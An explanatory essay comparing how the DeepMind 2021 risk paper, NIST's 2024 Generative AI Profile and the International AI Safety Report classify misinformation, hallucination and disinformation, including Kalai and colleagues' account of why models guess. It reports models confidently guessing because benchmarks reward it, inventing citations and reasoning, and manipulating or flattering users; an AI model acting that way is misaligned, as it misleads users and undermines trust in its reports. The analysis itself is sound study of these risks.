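# How language model risk taxonomies have classified misinformation since 2021

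## The three documents and where each puts misinformation

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Developers train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web: they adjust the program's internal numbers, its parameters, until it gives high probability to the sequences that occur in that text. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, write the usual construction as

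p(w) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

Here w is a sequence of T units, such as words, and each factor is the probability of a unit given all the units before it. A chatbot's answer is a sample from these probabilities. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true, so anyone who lists the risks of language models has to decide where to put false statements.

A risk taxonomy sorts the possible harms of a technology into named categories. It need not rank the harms by severity or likelihood, but the categories usually come in a numbered list, and readers tend to take a low number to mean a high priority.

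Three risk taxonomies have been widely used since 2021: the paper by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, a profile of generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the International AI Safety Report, which has had three editions. All three cover misinformation, but only the DeepMind paper has a category with that name.

### Who wrote the documents, and with what authority

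Weidinger and colleagues wrote their paper as part of a research programme at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. All 23 authors listed DeepMind as an affiliation, and three also listed a university. They started work in autumn 2020, finished in summer 2021 and released the paper that December, about a year before ChatGPT. Their evidence comes from models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, and they consider only text, not models that combine language with images. They wrote for organisations that work on language models, researchers looking for ways to reduce the harms, and the wider public. The paper has no official force, and they call it an initial taxonomy that others will need to update.

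They describe 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation harms
- malicious uses
- human-computer interaction harms
- automation, access and environmental harms

Each area has a mechanism, meaning the way the harm comes about, and a list of the types of harm that may follow. Each risk has an invented exchange with a chatbot, a description of the problem and any real cases found. Each risk is also marked "observed" if it is already well documented, or "anticipated" if it needs further analysis.

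NIST is the US Department of Commerce agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In January 2023 it released its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide for organisations that design, use or evaluate AI systems. The US government has since told NIST to remove references to misinformation from that framework. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to produce a companion to the framework for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sound or video. NIST published the companion in 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. Most people call it the Profile.

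Autio, Schwartz and six colleagues (2024) wrote NIST's Profile, with contributions from a public working group. NIST released a draft for comment in April 2024 and published the final text on 26 July. Use of both the framework and the Profile is voluntary. The Profile's two main parts are a description of 12 risks and a long list of suggested actions for handling them.

The 12 risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information; confabulation; dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; environmental impacts; harmful bias or homogenization; human-AI configuration; information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene, degrading or abusive content; and value chain and component integration. The list is alphabetical, so the positions of confabulation and information integrity do not reflect a ranking.

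The International AI Safety Report has the broadest mandate. In November 2023 governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international AI Safety Summit. The countries present, together with the European Union and the United Nations, agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired all three editions:

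- Bengio's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) came out in May 2024 with contributions from 75 experts.
- Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, followed in January 2025 with 96.
- Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the latest edition in February 2026 with over 100. They call it the second, since they do not count the interim one.

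Governments and international bodies nominated an advisory panel for each edition, and the British government has provided a secretariat throughout. But the writers had full discretion over the content, and a disclaimer in every edition separates its findings from the views of the governments that supported it. An official from the US Department of Commerce was on the panel for the first two editions, but the United States is not among the countries that Bengio and colleagues name for 2026. The writers address policymakers but recommend no specific policies.

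Bengio and his colleagues define their subject, "general-purpose AI", as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This includes language models, image generators, some robot controllers and programs that predict protein structure. All three editions sort the risks into the same three groups. Malicious use covers harm that someone intends, malfunction covers harm from a system that fails although its user means no harm, and systemic risk covers harm from wide deployment across society and the economy. Bengio and his colleagues warn that the EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale risk from general-purpose models, whether or not wide deployment is the cause.

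The 2026 edition is narrower than the earlier two. After consultation, it was limited to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. It drops the chapters on bias, the environment, privacy and copyright, and its systemic group has two chapters instead of six. The chapters that deal with falsehoods remain, under new titles.

### What the terms mean

Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind define disinformation as false information that someone created in order to mislead, and misinformation as false information without that explicit intent. NIST makes nearly the same distinction, but it includes misleading content as well as false content, and it considers the intent of those who spread the content as well as those who made it. If someone circulates a chatbot's error to deceive voters, the error is disinformation under NIST's definition. Its status is less clear under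 the DeepMind definition, because nobody created the error in order to mislead. NIST also counts content as disinformation if the intent is to harm others rather than deceive them.

Under both definitions, the intent belongs to a person, so a model that gives a wrong answer to someone who asked in good faith has produced misinformation. Weidinger and colleagues and NIST both use "deceive" to describe the effect of such an answer on a user who believes it, without implying that anyone intended to deceive.

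NIST uses "confabulation" for what most people call hallucination, which it defines as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". NIST reports that some commenters objected to "hallucination" because it attributes human characteristics to a machine. The objection seems to apply about as well to "confabulation", which psychiatrists use for patients who fill gaps in memory with invented events. NIST's term also covers output that departs from the user's prompt, and output that contradicts something the system produced earlier in the same context, even when no outside fact is involved. It applies mostly to text, since people often want invention in images, audio and video.

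Information integrity is harder to define because NIST uses the name of a good condition for a risk. NIST took the definition from a 2022 White House research roadmap, where the phrase covers the whole range of information in a society and how people create, exchange and consume it. Information has high integrity when people can trust it, which means that it is accurate, separates fact from opinion and inference, states any uncertainty, and can be traced to a source and verified. The risk is that generative AI makes it easier to produce material without these qualities, or to run large campaigns of misinformation and disinformation. The category therefore covers both intended and unintended falsehood, along with material that doesn't clearly separate fact from opinion.

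None of the three documents organises its categories by scale of harm, and most of the relevant categories contain harms at more than one scale. Individual harm falls on identifiable people, such as a patient whose doctor relied on a wrong machine-written summary. Societal harm falls on shared institutions or public trust; Weidinger and colleagues list wider distrust in shared information as a possible result of misinformation. Catastrophic harm is on the order of mass death or lasting collapse, and the DeepMind and NIST documents both exclude the more speculative future risks.

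### Where the falsehoods go

The table shows where each document puts each kind of falsehood. The entries for the International report are chapter titles from each edition's contents page.

| Document | False output that nobody intended | Deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Area III, Misinformation Harms | Area IV, Malicious Uses |
| NIST, 2024 | Risk 2, Confabulation; Risk 8, Information Integrity (for misinformation) | Risk 8, Information Integrity (for disinformation) |
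| Bengio, interim edition, 2024 | Malfunctions: Risks from product functionality issues (4.2.1) | Malicious use: Harm to individuals through fake content (4.1.1); Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion (4.1.2) |
| Bengio, first full edition, 2025 | Malfunctions: Reliability issues (2.2.1) | Malicious use: Harm to individuals through fake content (2.1.1); Manipulation of public opinion (2.1.2) |
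| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Malfunctions: Reliability challenges (2.2.1) | Malicious use: AI-generated content and criminal activity (2.1.1); Influence and manipulation (2.1.2) |

The DeepMind paper and the International report both divide the subject by whether a person meant harm. Weidinger and colleagues arrive at this division because they sort risks by mechanism. Area III covers harms that arise when a model assigns high probability to false, misleading, nonsensical or poor-quality information. It contains three risks: spreading false or misleading information, causing material harm with it (in medicine or law, for example), and leading users into unethical or illegal acts. Area IV covers harms that arise when people use the model to do damage. Two of its four risks involve deception: cheaper disinformation campaigns, and more effective fraud and impersonation. The other two, malicious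 code and illegitimate surveillance or censorship, have little to do with falsehood.

The International report has no separate chapter on false output. Bengio and colleagues list fabricated information under reliability, next to flawed computer code and misleading advice, which makes a false statement one of several ways a product can fail. The interim edition's summary is even vaguer, referring to users who misunderstand what a product can do. On its contents page, the phrase "hallucination of falsehoods" appears only in the chapter on technical remedies. These placements reflect how the report sorts topics, and false output may be as serious as a topic with its own chapter.

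The chapter titles have also moved away from terms about truth and falsehood. "Disinformation" last appears in one in May 2024, and "misinformation" never appears in any edition's chapter titles. By 2026 the nearest title is "Influence and manipulation", which could also cover a campaign that uses only true statements. The 2026 edition has a related chapter on systemic risk, "Risks to human autonomy", which covers automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. That chapter is about people's reliance on AI, whether the output is true or false.

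NIST's document is the only one of the three that does not sort risks by a single principle. NIST explains that it labelled each risk by its outcome, its object or its source, so some are risks "of" something and others are risks "to" something. Confabulation is a risk of the first type, something a system does, while information integrity is a risk to the information a society depends on. The two categories can overlap. A chatbot's invented court case is a confabulation when it appears on a lawyer's screen, and it becomes a matter of information integrity once people repeat it. NIST notes that generative AI can spread misinformation at scale, particularly when the content stems from confabulations.

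### NIST's footnote 5

NIST did suggest a way to fit its list into the International report's groups. In footnote 5 of the Profile, NIST says that organisations may sort the 12 risks further to suit their own approach, and offers "one possible way", which it derived in part from the interim International report. The result looks like this:

- Technical or model risks (malfunction): confabulation; harmful bias and homogenization; value chain and component integration; data privacy; dangerous or violent recommendations.
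- Misuse by humans (malicious use): CBRN information; data privacy; human-AI configuration; obscene, degrading or abusive content; information integrity; information security.
- Ecosystem or societal risks (systemic risk): data privacy; environmental impacts; intellectual property.

The Profile puts confabulation under malfunction and information integrity under misuse, and lists neither among the societal risks. This is surprising at first, because its section on information integrity warns that misinformation and disinformation may erode public trust in valid evidence, which is a societal harm.

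The three groups classify harms by where they start, which resolves most of the puzzle. A disinformation campaign starts with someone's intention, so it belongs under misuse, no matter how severe it is, how many people it reaches or what it does to public trust. The footnote is not a finding that false information does only private or minor damage.

That explanation works less well for the other half of the category. NIST's definition of information integrity includes misinformation, which is unintentional and therefore not misuse. NIST could have listed the category twice, since it listed data privacy in all three groups and says at the end of the footnote that some risks cut across them. It gives no reason for listing information integrity only once. Still, I don't think the omission supports much of a conclusion. The scheme is optional and appears in a footnote, and one of its entries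 ("dangerous or violent recommendations") does not match the name of any risk on the final list, which suggests that nobody checked it very closely.

### How the documents draw on one another

The footnote is also evidence that NIST drew on the interim International report. It links to the published version, which came out in May 2024, a month after NIST's draft, so NIST must have settled the wording between then and the end of July. NIST's borrowing from DeepMind is older and less conspicuous. The page of the Profile that describes confabulation links to the 2021 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, and the section on information integrity links to a 2023 paper by Weidinger and co-authors. NIST's reference list includes both papers and another by Weidinger and co-authors from 2022.

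That section also links to *Information Disorder*, a 2017 Council of Europe report by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan. They define disinformation by the intent to cause harm, which probably explains why NIST's definition mentions harm as well as deceit. The distinction between misinformation and disinformation is older than all three taxonomies and comes from the study of media and propaganda.

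The three documents also have people and institutions in common. Atoosa Kasirzadeh co-wrote the DeepMind paper and belongs to the writing group of the 2026 International report. Google DeepMind was among the companies that reviewed the 2025 and 2026 editions. NIST's parent department supplied the American member of the advisory panel in 2024 and 2025. None of this is improper, and some overlap is expected in a field this small. But when the documents agree, for instance in separating a model's errors from a propagandist's lies, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three groups working independently.

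## False statements that nobody intended

The DeepMind paper (Weidinger et al., 2021) has the longest explanation of why language models produce unintended falsehoods. NIST explains the problem in a few sentences, and the International report concentrates on kinds of failure and possible remedies. The DeepMind paper also predicts that building larger models would not be enough to solve the problem, which later work can test.

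### The DeepMind argument

Weidinger and colleagues start from the fact that a language model computes how probable a sentence is, not whether it is true, so a false sentence can be more probable than a true one. They use "true" in the ordinary sense of agreeing with the facts.

The training text makes unintended false statements more likely. It contains misinformation and deliberate lies, but also novels, poems and jokes, which include many false statements that mislead no one. "Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" (2021) gives the example "dragons live behind this mountain range". A model that represents its training text faithfully has to give such sentences some probability. This does no harm when a user wants a story, but the models of 2021 could not reliably tell a request for a story from a question about science. Frequency is also a poor guide to truth, since people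 write false statements such as "pigs fly" fairly often.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that even a model trained only on true sentences would produce false ones. A model that has read "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat" because it follows the same pattern, although Leila may have no cat. A model is useful largely because it can produce sentences that were not in its training text, but the same ability can produce falsehoods like this one. True and false sentences can also look almost identical, as "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" do.

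Finally, whether "I like you", "the sun is shining" or "Obama is president" is true depends on the speaker, the place and the date. The training text doesn't record these circumstances, so a model cannot learn them from it. According to Weidinger and colleagues, this arguably sets a theoretical limit on models that learn from text alone.

They conclude that scaling up "will be insufficient for fully resolving" the problem. The word "fully" makes this conclusion compatible with a large reduction in errors, and they do not estimate how many a larger model would make. They also leave open whether changes to the training or to the software around the model could fully resolve the problem.

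### The evidence in 2021

The main experimental support came from *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans. It is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, and it measures "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because people often give them. The questions need no specialist knowledge, and the models had to answer without seeing any worked examples. The large models of the time were much less truthful than humans, and Weidinger and colleagues cited the finding that larger models did worse than smaller ones.

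The larger models' lower scores make sense for these questions, because a larger model fits its training text more closely and is more likely to repeat a superstition that many people have written down. The benchmark concentrates on subjects where human writing is misleading, so the result does not mean that larger models were less accurate in general.

Weidinger and colleagues also cited two results about other kinds of error. Kassner and Schütze (2020) found that ELMo and BERT, two earlier language models, could not reliably distinguish a statement from its negation. Zhao and co-authors (2021) found that GPT-3 tended to produce common words when recalling facts. It would answer "America" when the correct answer was a name that is rare in the training data, such as Keetmanshoop, a town in Namibia. This differs from repeating a superstition because the wrong answer need not appear anywhere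 in the training data.

The failure that *TruthfulQA* measured has since become less common. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which post-training reduced how often models repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Post-training is the further training a model receives after it has learned from the main body of text, often using people's ratings of its answers. So the improvement came at least partly from something other than model size, as the 2021 argument would suggest.

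### A proof that true training text is not enough

Kalai and colleagues, a team of four with three members at OpenAI, proved a general version of the point about Leila's cat. They assumed that every sentence in the training data is true and asked how often a base model (a model before post-training) would still produce a plausible falsehood.

Their method is to compare producing sentences with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the sentences are true ones from the training distribution and half are falsehoods picked at random. The model "accepts" a sentence if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Let err_iiv be the share of the test that the model gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid"), and let err be the probability that the model produces a falsehood when it generates text. Then

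err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid sentences. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the sentences it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution.

Every falsehood that the model accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so a model that accepts a tenth of the falsehoods will produce one of them more than a tenth of the time. The model can also fail the test by rejecting true sentences, but the ones it rejects have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|. A well-calibrated model gives about the right total probability to everything it rejects, so the rest of that total must go to falsehoods. The factor of 2 is there because true and false sentences each make up half of the test.

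The two subtracted terms, |V|/|E| and δ, are usually small. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two acceptable ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about half a percent. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, because when δ is large, just scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would improve its training score.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many texts mention it. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance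 that the next item will be new. The result also fits what happened with rare names in GPT-3.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a May 2025 test of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model. The prompt asked for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told the model to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The proof supports the DeepMind claim about true training text, but it does not show that hallucination is unavoidable. It applies to calibrated base models, and Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know". That system would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use as a chatbot.

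*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on how reliable people perceive language models to be, summarises a proof by Xu and co-authors (2024) that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Xu and co-authors define hallucination as any mismatch between the model's output and the correct answer, which seems to count "I don't know" as a failure. If so, their proof is compatible with the previous result, because a model that can't answer every question correctly can still decline to answer the ones it would get wrong.

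### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing never lowers its score. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for admitting ignorance, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

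Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

Human ratings can have the same effect as the benchmarks. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident and fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible made-up answer can receive a higher reward in post-training than an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them.

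These accounts are plausible, but the case against benchmarks rests on an argument about incentives and a survey of ten tests. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it hallucinated less. Developers also choose their own training rewards, so a company could penalise wrong answers before public leaderboard scoring changes.

Some evidence suggests that models have the information they would need to abstain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work by Kadavath and co-authors, who found that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and note that post-training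 can upset calibration. These findings qualify the first step of the DeepMind argument. Although likelihood differs from truth, a model's probabilities can carry a good deal of information about truth, at least when there are only a few possible answers.

### What search and reasoning changed

The DeepMind argument is about a model that answers from its training alone. Many products now search the web or a database first and add what they find to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This partly answers the objection about time, since a model with today's news in its prompt does not have to rely on old text to name the president. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucinations. They also warn that the usual scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive, and that search may not help with mistakes that involve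 no outside facts.

Miscounting letters is a mistake of that kind. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The model processes the word in four chunks (D, EEP, SEE and K), which makes the individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and arrived at 1.

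But without a web search, R1 gave a false title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation and placed it at Harvard in 2005, although he wrote it at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. These are single examples, but they illustrate that writing out steps helps much more when the model can work out the answer from the prompt than when it has to know an arbitrary fact.

Bengio and colleagues, who cover models up to late 2025, report that hallucinations have generally become less likely but that even leading models still give confident wrong answers "at significant rates". They track this with SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark of short factual questions. They also cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

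That figure is not a general hallucination rate, and there probably can't be one, because the result of any test depends on the questions, whether the model can search, and whether the scoring allows it to decline to answer. The downward trend is therefore better established than any particular error rate. The DeepMind prediction has held up so far, partly because it was cautious. Errors have become less common but have not disappeared, and developers have needed more than larger models to reduce them.

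### NIST on invented citations and reasoning

NIST calls confabulation "a natural result of the way generative models are designed". Its explanation, which is similar to the first part of the DeepMind argument, is that a model approximates the statistical distribution of its training data, and text that fits the distribution may or may not be accurate. NIST leaves out the arguments about true training text and context. It expects the most trouble in long answers to open-ended prompts and in fields that require expertise or knowledge of the particular situation. One such field is law, where NIST cites research that found confabulation to be pervasive in the models of the time.

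NIST adds that a model may invent the support for an answer as well as the answer itself. The output may cite a source that does not exist or include logical steps that end in a false conclusion. NIST warns that such invented support may lead people to trust the output when they shouldn't.

Invented reasons and sources are a more serious problem than a wrong date, because people usually rely on reasons and sources to check a claim. A reader can expose a false citation by looking it up, but finding the flaw in a fluent argument takes more work and often some expertise. NIST wrote about this problem before reasoning models became common. Written steps like those that helped R1 count letters could make another model's wrong answer more convincing.

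In one of the DeepMind paper's made-up exchanges, a user asks about constant fights with his wife, and the chatbot cites a nonexistent 2021 study to claim that "physical escalation" helps in 65% of cases. Weidinger and colleagues use the exchange to illustrate how a model might lead someone to do harm, whereas NIST treats false support for a claim as something to watch for in any subject.

### The International report's reliability chapters

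Bengio's 2025 edition defines reliability as an AI system's ability to perform its intended function consistently. It lists "confabulations or hallucinations" as one kind of reliability failure, alongside failures of common-sense reasoning and contextual knowledge. It attributes these failures mainly to the technology's limitations and people's misconceptions about what it can do.

The edition's account of lawyers who used GPT-4 shows how the two causes combine. Some lawyers used the model in their work because it had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. It ranked substantially lower against people who had passed at the first attempt. Some of the lawyers faced professional consequences for errors in its output. The errors were a technical failure, but the lawyers had also taken the exam result as evidence of something it did not measure. Bengio adds that companies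 have an incentive to release products before anyone has evaluated them adequately, which aggravates both causes.

By 2026 the list of failures had grown to five: hallucination, basic reasoning failure, failure on unfamiliar inputs, misuse of tools by AI agents, and conflict or poor coordination between agents. An agent is a system that can act on its own, such as by sending a message or running code. Bengio and colleagues warn that errors can pass from one agent to another, and that people have fewer chances to intervene before an agent's mistake does damage.

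The word "hallucination" also covers more in the 2026 edition than in the 2025 edition. The 2025 edition gave inaccurate medical information and outdated information about events as examples of contextual knowledge failures, while the 2026 edition puts them under hallucination. A statement that was true when written but has since become false, like "Obama is president", has therefore changed category without any change in how models behave. Comparisons of the two editions' remarks on hallucination need to account for this.

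The later edition is more positive about remedies. In 2025 Bengio found no robust evidence that the proposed methods for reducing hallucination worked. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues said that new training methods and access to tools can make failures less likely. They recommended retrieval and additional training for factual accuracy or better reasoning to reduce hallucinations, but still concluded that no combination of methods ensures enough reliability for critical uses.

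The 2025 chapter lists "misinformation impacting governance processes" as a possible result of unreliable AI. The corresponding 2026 list has physical and psychological harm, reputational damage, financial loss and legal liability, but not misinformation.

### What the label of technical fault leaves out

Treating false output as a product failure makes sense for several reasons. Nobody has to prove that anyone meant to deceive. Engineers can measure the failure and try to reduce it, and governments can ask who should be liable. People can also ask how accurate a model must be before someone uses it for a given task. Weidinger and colleagues raise this question about medicine and law but don't propose a number.

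A risk classified as a malfunction can still be serious. In the International report, the malfunction group also contains loss of control, which some experts think could end in human extinction. NIST says the scale and impact of confabulation are difficult to estimate.

But "malfunction" is a misleading word for language models because it suggests a product that isn't working as its makers built it. NIST's explanation and the proof by Kalai and colleagues both imply that false output is to be expected when the initial training goes well. If so, developers have to change what they reward, rather than treat every falsehood as a defect to repair. Kalai and colleagues call their remedy "socio-technical" because it also depends on the people who run influential leaderboards.

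The label also draws attention to the model and away from its users. A lawyer's misunderstanding of an exam score, for example, is not a software fault. The effect of an error also depends on how many people repeat it, which a test of individual answers cannot measure. NIST covers this spread under information integrity.

Testing for errors is also difficult because it requires an answer key. Weidinger and colleagues point out that a model is more likely to reproduce whichever account of a historical event is most prominent in its training text. An accurate account may be rare because people passed it on by word of mouth, wrote it in a less common language or lived under censorship. If the testers take their answer key from the same published record, they will mark an inaccurate version from the model as correct.

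## Deliberate disinformation as a form of misuse

Weidinger and colleagues count an invented political scandal as malicious use if a propagandist asks a chatbot to write it, but not if the chatbot invents it by mistake. The text could be the same in both cases, so they base the distinction on whether someone set out to mislead people. The model helps the propagandist by automating the writing.

Distinguishing deliberate disinformation from accidental misinformation matters because a remedy for one can make the other worse. A model with access to recent news will make fewer outdated statements. But disinformation campaigns often draw on current events and topical jokes, so Weidinger and colleagues expect an up-to-date model to be more useful to the people who run them. In one of their invented exchanges, a user asks for an article about the vice president running a child pornography ring,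 and the chatbot writes it in the style of a news report. The model has done what the user wanted, so training it to answer honest questions more accurately would not solve this problem.

### Cheap text and false majorities

Weidinger and colleagues expect language models to make disinformation cheaper to produce in bulk. The model does not have to write well every time, because a person can choose the best of hundreds of drafts. They also cite a contrary prediction, from a 2021 paper by Tamkin and co-authors, that hiring people to write disinformation would cost less. Weidinger and colleagues offer no figures to settle the matter, and they say it is unclear whether propagandists have any incentive to pay for language models when simpler methods exist.

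The argument that language models make disinformation cheaper to produce has become stronger since then. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., 2025) cites research in which language models cut the cost of generating content by up to 70%, but only if the models are highly reliable.

Language models could also change the form of disinformation. The campaigns of 2021 mostly produced a small amount of fixed content and relied on it going viral. With a language model, a campaign could hold a separate conversation with each person and adapt its message to their replies.

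Weidinger and colleagues write that the biggest disinformation risk is "arguably" the creation of false "majority opinions", in which someone uses many fake contributions to make a view look more popular than it is. Their example is a 2017 consultation on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Automated submissions flooded the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator, and undermined the process. They also quote an estimate that bots published about a fifth of all tweets on the 2016 US presidential election and about a third of those on that year's Brexit vote. Their ranking covers only kinds of disinformation, not the other 20 risks in the paper.

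All of these cases predate GPT-2, so they needed only simple software. A language model would mainly vary the wording of the comments, making it harder for officials to tell that one person sent them all.

False majorities fit awkwardly with the paper's own definition of disinformation, which requires false information. A comment such as "I oppose this rule" is hardly a false statement of fact. The false claim is the implied one, that thousands of separate people wrote the comments, and a fact-checker would not find it by examining them one at a time.

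The direct evidence about language models in 2021 came mostly from demonstrations. A college student used GPT-3 to write a blog post that reached the top of Hacker News, a technology news site, and few readers noticed that a model had written it. McGuffie and Newhouse got GPT-3 to imitate the writing of violent far-right groups. Ranade and co-authors found that cybersecurity analysts believed fake threat reports written by GPT-2, which could distract them from real threats. These cases show that models could write convincing text, but none measured how a disinformation campaign affected public opinion. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge such effects are difficult to assess, and they label the risk "anticipated".

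### Fraud and targeted manipulation

The DeepMind taxonomy has a separate entry for fraud, scams and "more targeted manipulation". Sending a million scam emails was already cheap, so Weidinger and colleagues expect models to make each attempt more effective rather than cheaper. In 2021, most scams opened with an automated message, and a human took over once the victim replied. A model that could handle the first few replies would identify the most gullible people before the fraudster spent any time on them. Someone could also train a model on a person's messages and use it to ask that person's relatives for money.

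A manipulator could also use a model of this kind to test several messages on a simulation of the target, then send the one that got the desired response. Weidinger and colleagues compare this to a known attack on neural networks, in which an attacker who cannot see inside a network builds a similar one and looks for tricks that work on both. They cite a 2017 experiment in which Lewis and co-authors built a software agent that simulated the rest of a conversation before choosing what to write, and suggest that political campaigns could choose their messages in the same way.

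A message chosen like this might be entirely true. So the DeepMind paper already covered manipulation without falsehood, but under fraud rather than disinformation.

Sorting by intent is easier for taxonomy writers than for a company that runs a chatbot. A user who asks for an email in the voice of a famous journalist may want it for a comedy sketch or a scam. Weidinger and colleagues point out that the request may be identical in both cases, and that telling them apart may require knowing a lot about the context.

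### NIST on deliberate disinformation

NIST covers deliberate disinformation in part of its short section on information integrity. Like Weidinger and colleagues, it expects generative AI to increase the scale and sophistication of disinformation. NIST is concerned about messages aimed at particular demographic groups, while Weidinger and colleagues also consider messages aimed at a single person.

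The larger difference is that NIST includes images, audio and video. It warns about deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic pictures or recordings, and says that even very subtle changes to an image or text can affect how people perceive it. It also mentions propaganda images that do not look like photographs. These could help a campaign reach more people on social media, even though they may not convince anyone that an event took place.

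NIST's main example is a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon. The image went viral and briefly caused the stock market to drop. NIST uses it to illustrate the effects of both misinformation and disinformation, and does not say who made it or why. Under NIST's definitions, the image could have been disinformation when its maker posted it and misinformation when someone who believed it passed it on. Since one image was enough to move the market, how fast people shared it mattered more than how many fakes anyone could produce.

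Deception also appears in other parts of the Profile. Content that impersonates someone comes under information integrity, but phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or other sensitive information) comes under information security. Fake intimate images have their own category. To estimate the total harm from deliberate deception, an organisation would have to combine several of NIST's risks. The section on information integrity does not estimate how many people disinformation persuades.

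### One chapter in three editions

All three editions of the International report put the chapter on influencing people with AI under malicious use, but its heading and subject have changed.

The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, chaired by Bengio and published in May 2024, had a section called "Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion". Like NIST, it defined disinformation by the intent of whoever made or spread it. The section was mainly about politics, including deepfakes of candidates and persuasive campaign messages, and it called persuasion through conversation an underexplored frontier. The report cautioned that some of the malicious uses it listed might not be serious risks at present and were included for completeness.

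The January 2025 edition used the heading "Manipulation of public opinion". Bengio defined "AI-generated fake content" instead of disinformation, describing it as content that depicts people or events falsely in a malicious or deceptive way. The section still focused on society as a whole, and a neighbouring chapter covered fake content that harms individuals. The 2025 edition discussed in more detail whether manipulation campaigns work, and included a diagram of the stages between someone's intention to manipulate opinion and an effect on society. There was strong evidence that AI could create the content, but much less evidence about the later stages. Bengio attributed the shortage to gaps in the research and warned against treating it as proof that campaigns are ineffective.

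By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were using the heading "Influence and manipulation". They define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and contrast it with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about the boundary between the two. The definition also covers true statements, such as one that leaves out an important fact.

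The new chapter covers political propaganda, scams, AI sales agents, companion apps and advertisements in chatbot conversations. Although it is in the malicious-use group, it also includes flattery and emotional dependence where no user means harm. Bengio and colleagues explain that far more people now talk to AI systems, with ChatGPT's weekly users rising from 200 million to 700 million in a year. As a result, researchers have moved from studying misleading content for a mass audience to studying subtler kinds of manipulation.

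Descriptions of one experiment illustrate the change. Costello and co-authors had GPT-4 argue with people who believed in conspiracy theories, and their belief declined. In 2024 Bengio took the result as a sign that conversational AI could have a very powerful persuasive effect. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues described it as arguably beneficial persuasion. The experiment fits much better in a chapter on influence than in one on disinformation, because the model was arguing against false beliefs.

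The 2026 chapter still warns that political actors may use AI to spread extremist views and that manipulative content could reduce public trust in sources of information, so the change of heading does not mean that it treats disinformation as less serious. It groups these dangers with others that work through the same kind of influence.

### What persuasion experiments have found

In most of these experiments, people rate how much they agree with a statement, read a text or talk to a model, and then rate their agreement again. The table lists the experiments that Bengio and colleagues selected as representative, with effects in percentage points.

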